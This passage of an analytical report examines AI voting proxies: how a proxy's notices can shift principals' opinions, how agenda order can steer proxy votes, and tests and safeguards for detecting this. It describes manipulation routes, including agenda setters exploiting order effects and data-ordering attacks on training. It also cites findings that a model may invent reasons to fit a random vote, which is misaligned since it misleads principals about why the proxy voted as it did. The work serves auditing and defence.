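The top row exaggerates the effect, because participants had been less confident about the answers they later accepted. Of all altered answers, including corrected ones, about 26% and 27% had changed sides after a week, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ones. On average, altered answers shifted in the false direction by 12 to 13 points out of 100 within minutes and 5 to 7 points a week later, beyond any shift in unaltered answers. The effect is modest, but a proxy's guesses are often close to 50-50, and people with weak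 opinions, for whom a proxy has to guess most, were the most open to influence.

Half the participants only had to confirm the answers on the screen, while the other half also explained them. In Strandberg and colleagues' combined data from the two experiments, accepted answers moved about 20 points after confirmation alone and about 30 after an explanation. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. A proxy that writes "You voted yes on the bus levy. Can you tell me why?" would be asking for the kind of explanation that made the shift larger.

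Other studies found weaker effects on people's broader judgments. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues altered New Yorkers' comparisons of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 US election to make them look more neutral. Of the people whose answers were altered, 94% justified the neutral result, yet this group rated the two candidates' competence no differently from a control group. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), people came to prefer faces that had been falsely presented as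 their choices, but the effect had disappeared by a later follow-up.

### When the principal knows that a proxy cast the vote

The participants in these experiments believed the altered answers were their own. According to *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, people seem to infer their reasons from a record of their choices, even when the record is wrong. A principal who knows that a proxy cast the vote has less reason to treat it as a fact about herself.

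In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) tested this difference with holiday destinations. They had 21 people rate 80 places and then choose between pairs of them. The researchers told them that the names flashed up too briefly to notice, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to the places they had supposedly picked. In two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choices, and the ratings didn't change.

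*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), by Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, found the same contrast two and a half to three years afterwards. Only nine people in each group took part in the follow-up, and some of the computer group's early ratings came from the 2010 study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

This is the best reason to expect a smaller effect from a clearly labelled proxy vote. But a study with groups this small could easily miss a modest effect. The computer also chose at random and didn't claim to know anything about the participants, whereas a proxy presents its vote as its best estimate of what the principal wants. She may well take the vote as information about herself, as people sometimes do when a friend describes them.

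A proxy's notice also usually gives reasons, and Shkolnikov's experiments showed that a model may write these to fit a random draw. If the resident finds such a reason convincing and repeats it to her proxy, it becomes one of her statements. The choice-blindness participants had to think of their own reasons, so those studies don't show how much reading a machine's reasons would influence her.

An app can also lose the label by listing every vote under "your voting record". A year later, the principal may not remember which votes she cast herself, and she is then in much the same position as the Swedish participants.

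### How much an answer is worth after the vote

Suppose that the proxy in the surveillance example votes yes on station cameras (M1), tells its principal, and asks whether she supports them. Let *s* be the share of people who would have said no but now say yes because they have seen the vote. Type A would have said yes with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.5, so

P(yes | A) = 0.9 + 0.1*s*

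P(yes | B) = 0.5 + 0.5*s*

Her yes multiplies the odds of type A by 1.8 if the vote influences nobody, but by 1 if it wins over everybody, in which case her yes carries no information. Approving face matching at stations (M2) requires a multiplier above 1.5, so *s* must be below about 0.23.

The formulas are the same as the earlier ones for silence, with *s* in place of 1 − *ac*. If a fifth of the opponents in a group have changed their answer, a yes from that group is exactly as strong evidence as silence from people who read and correct four-fifths of wrong votes.

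The Swedish experiments give a rough idea of *s*. Within minutes, the false feedback moved about 35% of the answers that would otherwise have stayed on the original side in the first experiment, and 27% in the second. A week later, the figures were about 16% and 12%. By these estimates, a yes given straight after the notice is too weak to justify a yes on face matching, but a yes given a week later is just strong enough. The figures for a labelled proxy vote are probably lower, because these participants thought the answers were their own.

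If she says no, the multiplier is 0.1(1 − *s*) / 0.5(1 − *s*), which is 0.2 whatever *s* is. A proxy should therefore give less weight to her agreement with a vote she has already seen, but full weight to her disagreement. This assumes that seeing the vote only makes people more likely to agree with it, and that it influences both types equally. Seeing the vote may also slightly shift the views of people who object to it. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, participants who took longer over an altered answer before correcting it ended up slightly closer to it.

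### The order of the questions

A proxy that asks for guidance may influence the answers even if it never mentions a vote. If it asks about each measure as it comes up, whoever sets the timetable also sets the order of the questions.

Survey researchers distinguish two ways in which an earlier question can change a later answer. In an *assimilation effect*, the later answer moves towards the earlier one. For example, someone who has just accepted station cameras may see face matching as a small addition. In a *contrast effect*, the later answer moves away from the earlier one, as when the same person notices how much further face matching goes. An agenda setter who wants face matching at stations might therefore ask about cameras first, hoping for assimilation, or about city-wide face matching first, hoping the contrast makes the station version look mild. Choosing the wrong order would reduce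 support for the station version, but the setter could test both orders in an opinion poll without access to the proxy's software.

The principal would face the same influences if she voted in person on the same timetable, but the proxy can carry their effect over to other measures because it reuses her answer. Suppose the order of the questions turns her no on M2 into a yes. That yes multiplies the odds of type A by 4, from 0.67 to 2.67. The proxy needs odds of only 2 to approve city-wide face matching, so it would approve that measure too, without asking her. In person, she could have accepted face matching at stations and still rejected it for the whole city.

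The agenda also affects which questions the proxy asks the principal. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues, which asks for help when it is unsure, would ask 40% of the time about station cameras and 60% of the time about either face-matching measure. If the council opens with city-wide face matching, the principal's first recorded statement on surveillance is more likely to be a reaction to the most extreme proposal.

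Earlier answers may also protect people from the influence of a false score. Hall and colleagues asked participants how they intended to vote both before and after the election survey. They suspect that asking beforehand reduced the effect of the false score, because people want to be consistent. Every participant was asked the first question, so the study could not test this.

### What people choose to tell a proxy

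Even a principal who never sees a vote decides how much to tell her proxy. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models this decision for two people, Alice and Bob, who each have an AI representative. Each person's preferred outcome is a point on a line. Each representative starts at the AI's default position and moves closer to its person's preferred outcome as that person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the representatives' positions. Each person tries to minimise the squared distance between this decision and their preferred outcome, plus the effort of revealing information.

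The model assumes that full disclosure takes infinite effort, so nobody reveals everything. People with opposed preferences reveal more in the model than people who agree. Alice and Bob can rely on each other's disclosures when they want similar things, but each has to offset the other's influence when they disagree.

This example uses the functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations. Alice and Bob each reveal a share *α* of their preferences, which takes an effort of −ln(1 − *α*), and the AI's default is 0. If both want 3, each keeps revealing more until the gain from revealing a little more, 9(1 − *α*), equals the extra effort, 1 / (1 − *α*). This gives *α* = 2/3 and a decision of 2 instead of 3. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, the gain stays at 9 however much they reveal, so each reveals 8/9. The decision is then 0, the same as if they had voted in person.

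The problem gets worse if the example is extended to larger groups, which the paper doesn't do. If *n* people all want 3, each reveals a share *α* of their preferences, where (1 − *α*)² = *n* / 18. Eight people would each reveal a third and get a decision of 1. With 18 or more, nobody would reveal anything, and the group would get the AI's default, which none of them wants. Real people don't calculate like this, and many would talk to a proxy because they enjoy giving their opinion. But each voter has little influence in a large electorate, so the model gives some reason to expect short and patchy statements.

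A proxy shouldn't take a principal's silence on an issue as indifference, because she may expect others to speak up. It also shouldn't assume that she cares most about the issues she writes about most, since she may have written about them because she expected strong opposition. An agenda setter who schedules a bitterly contested measure early could prompt people to say more about that issue than about others they care about just as much.

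Chen and colleagues model how much people reveal and assume that whatever they reveal is true. But a principal could misstate her views, like the government member in List's example. She could claim to oppose all cameras so that her proxy would never approve face matching.

### Collecting statements more carefully

The simplest precaution is to ask for the principal's views before she sees any vote. A statement from the day she sets up the proxy can't be a reaction to the bus vote. Reminding her later of what she actually said seems fairly safe, since people in the Swedish election study who discussed their unaltered answers hardly changed their voting intentions. But early statements become outdated, and nobody can give a view on a measure that doesn't exist yet.

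Asking about principles before particular measures may not solve this. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues found that participants corrected 44% of reversed principles and 50% of reversed positions on current issues, with no reliable difference between the two. The reason to ask about principles first is that the principal can state them before anyone has set an agenda. But principles leave more to the proxy's judgment. For example, "Privacy matters more than convenience" doesn't settle whether to put cameras in a station where people have been attacked.

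For later statements, the proxy can store the date, the exact question, the questions that came just before it, and any notices about related votes that the principal had already opened. It can use this record to decide which statements to discount. If she agrees with a vote after reading about it, the proxy can give her agreement little weight at first and ask again some weeks later, when the influence of the notice has probably faded. Her disagreement counts in full immediately, as does anything she said before the vote.

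The proxy could also pick a few of the month's measures and ask the principal for her views on them before revealing how it voted on any. If it draws these questions from a fixed list in random order, the council's timetable no longer determines which comes first. Different principals would then get different orders, so order effects would partly cancel out across the electorate, although each person's answers would still depend on the order she got. Notices should say "your proxy voted yes" rather than "you voted yes", and shouldn't ask the principal to defend the vote.

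Nobody in these experiments tested such rules on a voting proxy, and discounting her agreement has a drawback, because people do change their minds for good reasons. If a resident reads about the bus vote, thinks about it and decides that she likes buses, a proxy that keeps discounting that view puts her old opinion above her present one. An instruction on a particular measure should therefore always take effect, whatever prompted it. The discount should apply only when the proxy uses her statement to predict her views on other measures, and it should end once she repeats the view unprompted.

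However people react to notices, the statements-only rule prevents the proxy's vote from counting as evidence by itself. An agenda setter can still steer the proxy through the principal, but these changes make that much harder. The principal would have to read the notice, adopt the proxy's position and state it to the proxy before the next measure comes up, which can't happen if she never opens her notices.

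## How to test a proxy for order effects and limit them

A leftover conversation or an old summary can let one vote influence the next, even though a supplier may claim that its proxy ignores its own votes. Checking that claim requires testing the finished product. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a voting proxy. The three tests proposed here adapt experiments that researchers ran on language models for other purposes.

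### An audit of question order

The closest existing work is *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026). Kang asked a language model pairs of two-option questions in both orders. After the first question, Kang wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the model's probability of choosing each answer to the second. Multiplying these probabilities by the model's probability of giving the corresponding first answer gives the probability of every pair of answers in each order.

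Kang starts from a pattern in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people rated Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed a question about Al Gore. For Gore, the share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Yet the share of people who rated the two men differently was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. This pattern, called the *QQ equality*, holds closely in dozens of surveys.

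The QQ equality would be a poor test of whether order affects a proxy's votes, because Kang proves that a system can satisfy it exactly even when the order changes its answers. Suppose a proxy draws its votes at random, but repeats its previous vote half the time. In the surveillance example, its chance of voting yes on M2 is 0.44 if M2 comes first, and 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.55 if M2 follows M1. The two votes differ 26% of the time in either order, so a tester who checked only how often they differ would miss the effect.

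Kang tried the audit on 18 pairs of questions with one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In 17 pairs, most of Kang's measurements showed the model giving one answer a probability above 99%. Order still affected the answers. In one pair, for example, the model answered no to both questions every time in one order, but yes to both 39% of the time in the other. Swapping the labels A and B on the options also changed the results considerably in 8 of the 13 pairs with such labels. The audit was a pilot, and the same model's behaviour changed sharply when Armstrong reworded its system prompt, so these results are weak evidence about other models.

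Kang's precautions are still useful for testing a proxy. The tester should pick measures the proxy is unsure about, because a prediction of 0.99 has little room to move. The ballot should list "yes" first in half the runs and "no" first in the rest. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer options moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to hide a real effect of the agenda.

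### Running the same measures in many orders

The *reordering test* measures the total effect of the agenda:

1. Fix the principal's own statements and give the proxy an empty voting record.
2. Have the proxy vote on the same measures in, say, ten random orders. Let it update its memory between votes as it normally would, and reset it after each run.
3. Run each order several times.
4. Count how often the vote on a measure differs between two runs in different orders, and how often it differs between two runs in the same order.

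Runs in the same order differ only by chance, so the tester measures how often their votes differ and subtracts that rate from the rate between different orders. If a clear difference remains, the order is changing votes. For the self-updating proxy in the surveillance example, the votes on M2 and M3 each differ in 5 of the 15 possible pairs of orders and the vote on M1 never differs, so the average rate across the three motions is 22%.

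The principal's statements must stay in the same order throughout the test. In *Order Matters* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues gave language models ten sets of worked examples, each in ten random orders. Reordering a set changed accuracy by an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, almost as much as using a different set (2.3 points). A proxy could therefore vote differently because someone shuffled the principal's statements, even if it had never seen its own earlier votes.

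The tester should also not tell the proxy the results of the votes. A principal who wants a tennis court only if the swimming pool fails would want her proxy to take the result into account, and that would look like an order effect in this test.

Testing random orders can miss the one that an agenda setter would choose. Only one of the six orders in the surveillance example steers the proxy, and ten random draws would miss it 16% of the time. With twenty measures, ten draws would almost certainly miss any particular order. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead tried every order of two to six worked examples with LLaMA-3-8B, on 100 cases from each of two tasks. The worst order reduced the model's score to half its average or less in over 50% of cases on one task and over 80% on the other.

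Six measures can be ordered in 720 ways, so a tester can try them all. For longer agendas, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to propose harmful orders, and it did nearly as well as the full search. The tester should then rerun the worst order several times, because the worst result out of 720 may be partly due to chance.

A self-updating proxy would pass the reordering test if it drew its votes at random in proportion to its predictions, even though it would still learn from its own votes.

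### Flipping the recorded votes

The *flipping test* changes the proxy's record and leaves the agenda alone. It extends Armstrong's method, in which two conversations differed only in one earlier yes or no:

1. Let the proxy vote on several measures, then make two copies of its memory.
2. In one copy, reverse every proxy-cast vote, using the source tags to find them.
3. Delete all notices and summaries based on those votes from both copies. If the proxy normally keeps summaries, have it write new ones.
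4. Ask both copies to vote on the same new measure, several times each.
5. Repeat the test, this time reversing votes that the principal cast in person.

If the two copies disagree with each other more often than repeated runs of one copy do, the proxy's earlier votes are affecting its later ones. The tester should count changes in both directions, because an earlier yes made a later yes less likely for some of Armstrong's question pairs. Reversing the principal's own votes should change some of the proxy's later votes. If it doesn't, the proxy may be ignoring its whole record, and passing the test wouldn't be evidence that it can tell her votes from its own.

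This test can show which rule a proxy follows. Under the statements-only rule, reversing proxy-cast votes should have no effect. Under the uncorrected-votes rule, it may have an effect, but only if the principal read about those votes and let them stand. The tester should therefore separately reverse the votes she never saw. If that changes later votes, the proxy breaks both rules. A proxy that keeps a separate record of commitments should respond only to votes that other people have relied on.

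### Showing, hiding or relabelling the record

The *labelling test* shows whether accurately labelling the proxy-cast votes is enough to limit order effects or whether an engineer has to remove them. The tester prepares three versions of one record. The first labels the proxy-cast votes accurately, the second replaces each of them with a blank, and the third labels them as votes that another proxy cast for a stranger. The proxy then votes on the same new measures with each version.

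Tests that show or hide an answer can follow the design Kumaran and colleagues used. In some of their trials, a fictitious second model agreed with the first answer, which comes close to attributing that answer to someone else.

The tester can estimate the noise by running the version with blanks repeatedly. Small differences in wording can also change a model's answer, so the tester should word each version in several ways.

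If the true record changes the proxy's votes but the stranger's record does not, the model is using the label, and a clearer label may solve the problem. If the stranger's record changes the proxy's votes just as much, the model is responding to votes in its prompt regardless of who cast them, and the engineer has to remove them.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the proxy votes yes on a measure about half the time. With *n* runs of each of two versions, the standard error of the difference in their yes rates is √(0.5 / *n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

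*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 / *d*)²

Detecting a 10-point effect (*d* = 0.10) takes about 390 runs of each version, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,570. Telling the two effects apart also takes about 1,570, because the difference between them is 5 points. Some developers let outsiders read a model's probabilities directly, and Armstrong and Kang read them from open-weight models. One such reading can replace hundreds of runs in the flipping and labelling tests.

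More runs don't make up for having too few measures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. If the effect of the record had a standard deviation of 15 points across measures, testing twenty measures would leave a standard error of 3.4 points, however often the tester ran them. Detecting an average effect of 5 points would take at least 70 measures.

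Testing every version on the same measures makes small differences between versions much easier to detect, because a hard measure is then hard for all of them. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points without pairing, and 2 to 4 points when the problems are paired and repeated answers are averaged.

### Whether using the record helps

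A proxy that fails these tests might still represent its principal better than one that passes them. The uncorrected-votes rule, for example, deliberately makes later votes depend on earlier ones. To check whether this helps, the tester can have principals vote themselves on a random selection of measures before they see any proxy's vote. Versions of the proxy that follow different rules then vote on the same measures, and the tester compares how often each version matches its principals.

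*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) similarly compared an AI agent that learned from people's choices with one that followed their written instructions. The agent that learned from choices matched about three-quarters of participants at least as well as the other did. It learned from choices that participants had made themselves, so the result supports learning from votes cast in person, not from a proxy's guesses. Many participants misjudged which agent matched them better, so they handed their decisions to the worse match. A supplier therefore can't replace the comparison by asking users which design they prefer.

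One principal can't cast enough votes to show which of two versions of a proxy is better. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of measures, and one matches the principal 5 percentage points more often overall. Detecting that difference would take about 300 votes that the principal casts personally, so a supplier would have to combine results from many users. The version that does better on average might still do worse for a minority of them.

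### What order alone can do to a learner

If a supplier fine-tunes a proxy on votes as they come in, the voting timetable also sets the order of the training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, studied attackers who changed only that order, without adding, removing or altering any examples. Models usually train on small batches of examples, and the attackers regrouped the examples according to how badly a second model did on each one.

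On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy on new pictures fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. Those figures come from the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still observing it, and in almost all later passes the model did little better than guessing. When the attackers kept each batch intact and only changed the order of the batches, accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. This weaker attack made almost no difference on a task of sorting news articles by topic.

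The fall in accuracy to the level of guessing is a generous upper bound on what an agenda setter could do by reordering a fixed set of training examples, since no council can sort thousands of examples by how hard a model finds them. The attack itself might do more damage, because Shumailov and colleagues used a weak second model and expect a better one to be more effective. A much smaller change had much less effect in *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), where putting 100 chosen examples at the start of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits lowered accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%. Part of that drop may be chance, because each setting was run only once and choosing 50 examples did less harm than choosing 20.

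No such bound applies to a self-updating proxy. In these experiments, the correct answers stayed the same whatever the order, but with a self-updating proxy the order also determines which votes enter the training data. Shuffling the data doesn't stop the attacks, because the attacker can rearrange it afterward. Shumailov and colleagues say that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. Even a truly random order wouldn't correct votes that the proxy had already cast wrongly.

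### Predicting each vote twice

A proxy can also check itself while in use by predicting each vote twice, once using the votes it cast earlier and once without them. If both predictions lead to the same vote, it casts that vote. Otherwise, it asks the principal or abstains.

In the surveillance example, after the yes on M1, the prediction for M2 is 0.53 with the proxy's own vote and 0.44 without it, so the proxy asks the principal. Both predictions for M3 are then above one half if she says yes and below it if she says no, so one question is enough. In the other five orders, the two predictions lead to the same vote on every motion, so the proxy never has to ask.

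With this check, the proxy casts only votes that it would cast based on the principal's statements alone. The order of measures can still change which questions the proxy asks her, and so what she tells it.

This method requires an extra prediction for every vote and some questions to the voter. If predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the record moved each by 0.05, about 5% would cross one half. A voter with 300 measures a year would get about 15 questions. Random variation in a language model's predictions would add more questions, unless the proxy averaged several predictions for each measure.

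Abstaining can help the agenda setter. If 1,000 proxies that would have voted no on M2 all abstain, the setter faces 1,000 fewer opposing votes. So when the principal doesn't answer, the proxy should use the prediction based on her statements alone. A supplier that already follows the statements-only rule doesn't need the second prediction to vote, but it can still make one occasionally to check whether the record would have changed anything.

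### Changing the agenda

People who run a vote can also limit order effects, without access to anyone's proxy, by putting linked measures on one ballot. This works only if each proxy predicts all its votes from the same record before it logs any of them.

Voting on everything at once makes linked choices harder. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) gives the example of a city that votes on whether to sponsor a sports team and whether to build a stadium. Someone who wants the stadium only if the team comes has to guess whether the sponsorship will pass. Some measures also can't wait for a joint ballot. And whoever decides which measures count as linked gains some of the power that the joint ballot was meant to remove.

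Each measure should still get its own yes or no. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* discusses the danger of combining measures into a package. Suppose two of five residents support each of three measures, so that each would fail three to two. If the support comes from three residents who each like two of the measures and care equally about all three, a package of all three passes three to two.

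Another option is to choose the order at random. Three surveillance measures can be put in six orders, so the one that steers the proxy has a one-in-six chance of being drawn. If 1,000 similar proxies share a single draw, they will still all wrongly vote yes on city-wide face matching when that order comes up. If the measures are on the same ballot and each proxy draws its own order, about 167 proxies will vote yes on it, instead of all or none.

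The next table gives the average chance that a self-updating proxy's vote matches its principal's if the agenda setter wants the order M1, M2, M3. It uses the same invented probabilities as before.

| Safeguard | Average match | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | The agenda setter can steer the proxy |
| Order drawn by lot | 60% | Measures may come up in an impractical order |
| One ballot, with a separate vote on each measure | 63% | Voters must guess the results of linked measures |
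| Two predictions, and the principal doesn't answer | 63% | An extra prediction for every vote |
| Two predictions, and the principal answers | 78% | An extra prediction and some of her time |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from having her answer on M2, which any proxy could get by asking her. Drawing lots does worst among the safeguards because it leaves the proxy's error in place. It also works badly for some agendas, since a city can't sensibly vote on software for station cameras before deciding whether to install the cameras.

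An agenda setter who can add measures can largely defeat the lottery. For example, the proxy for the principal who probably opposes surveillance (P(A) = 0.1) accepts city-wide face matching after five mild camera measures. If the setter proposes five mild measures, all of them come before face matching in one in six draws. With ten, at least five come first in 55% of draws, and with twenty, in 76%. A lottery therefore needs a limit on how many similar measures one proposer can enter. The draw should also be public, since whoever controls the random numbers controls the order.
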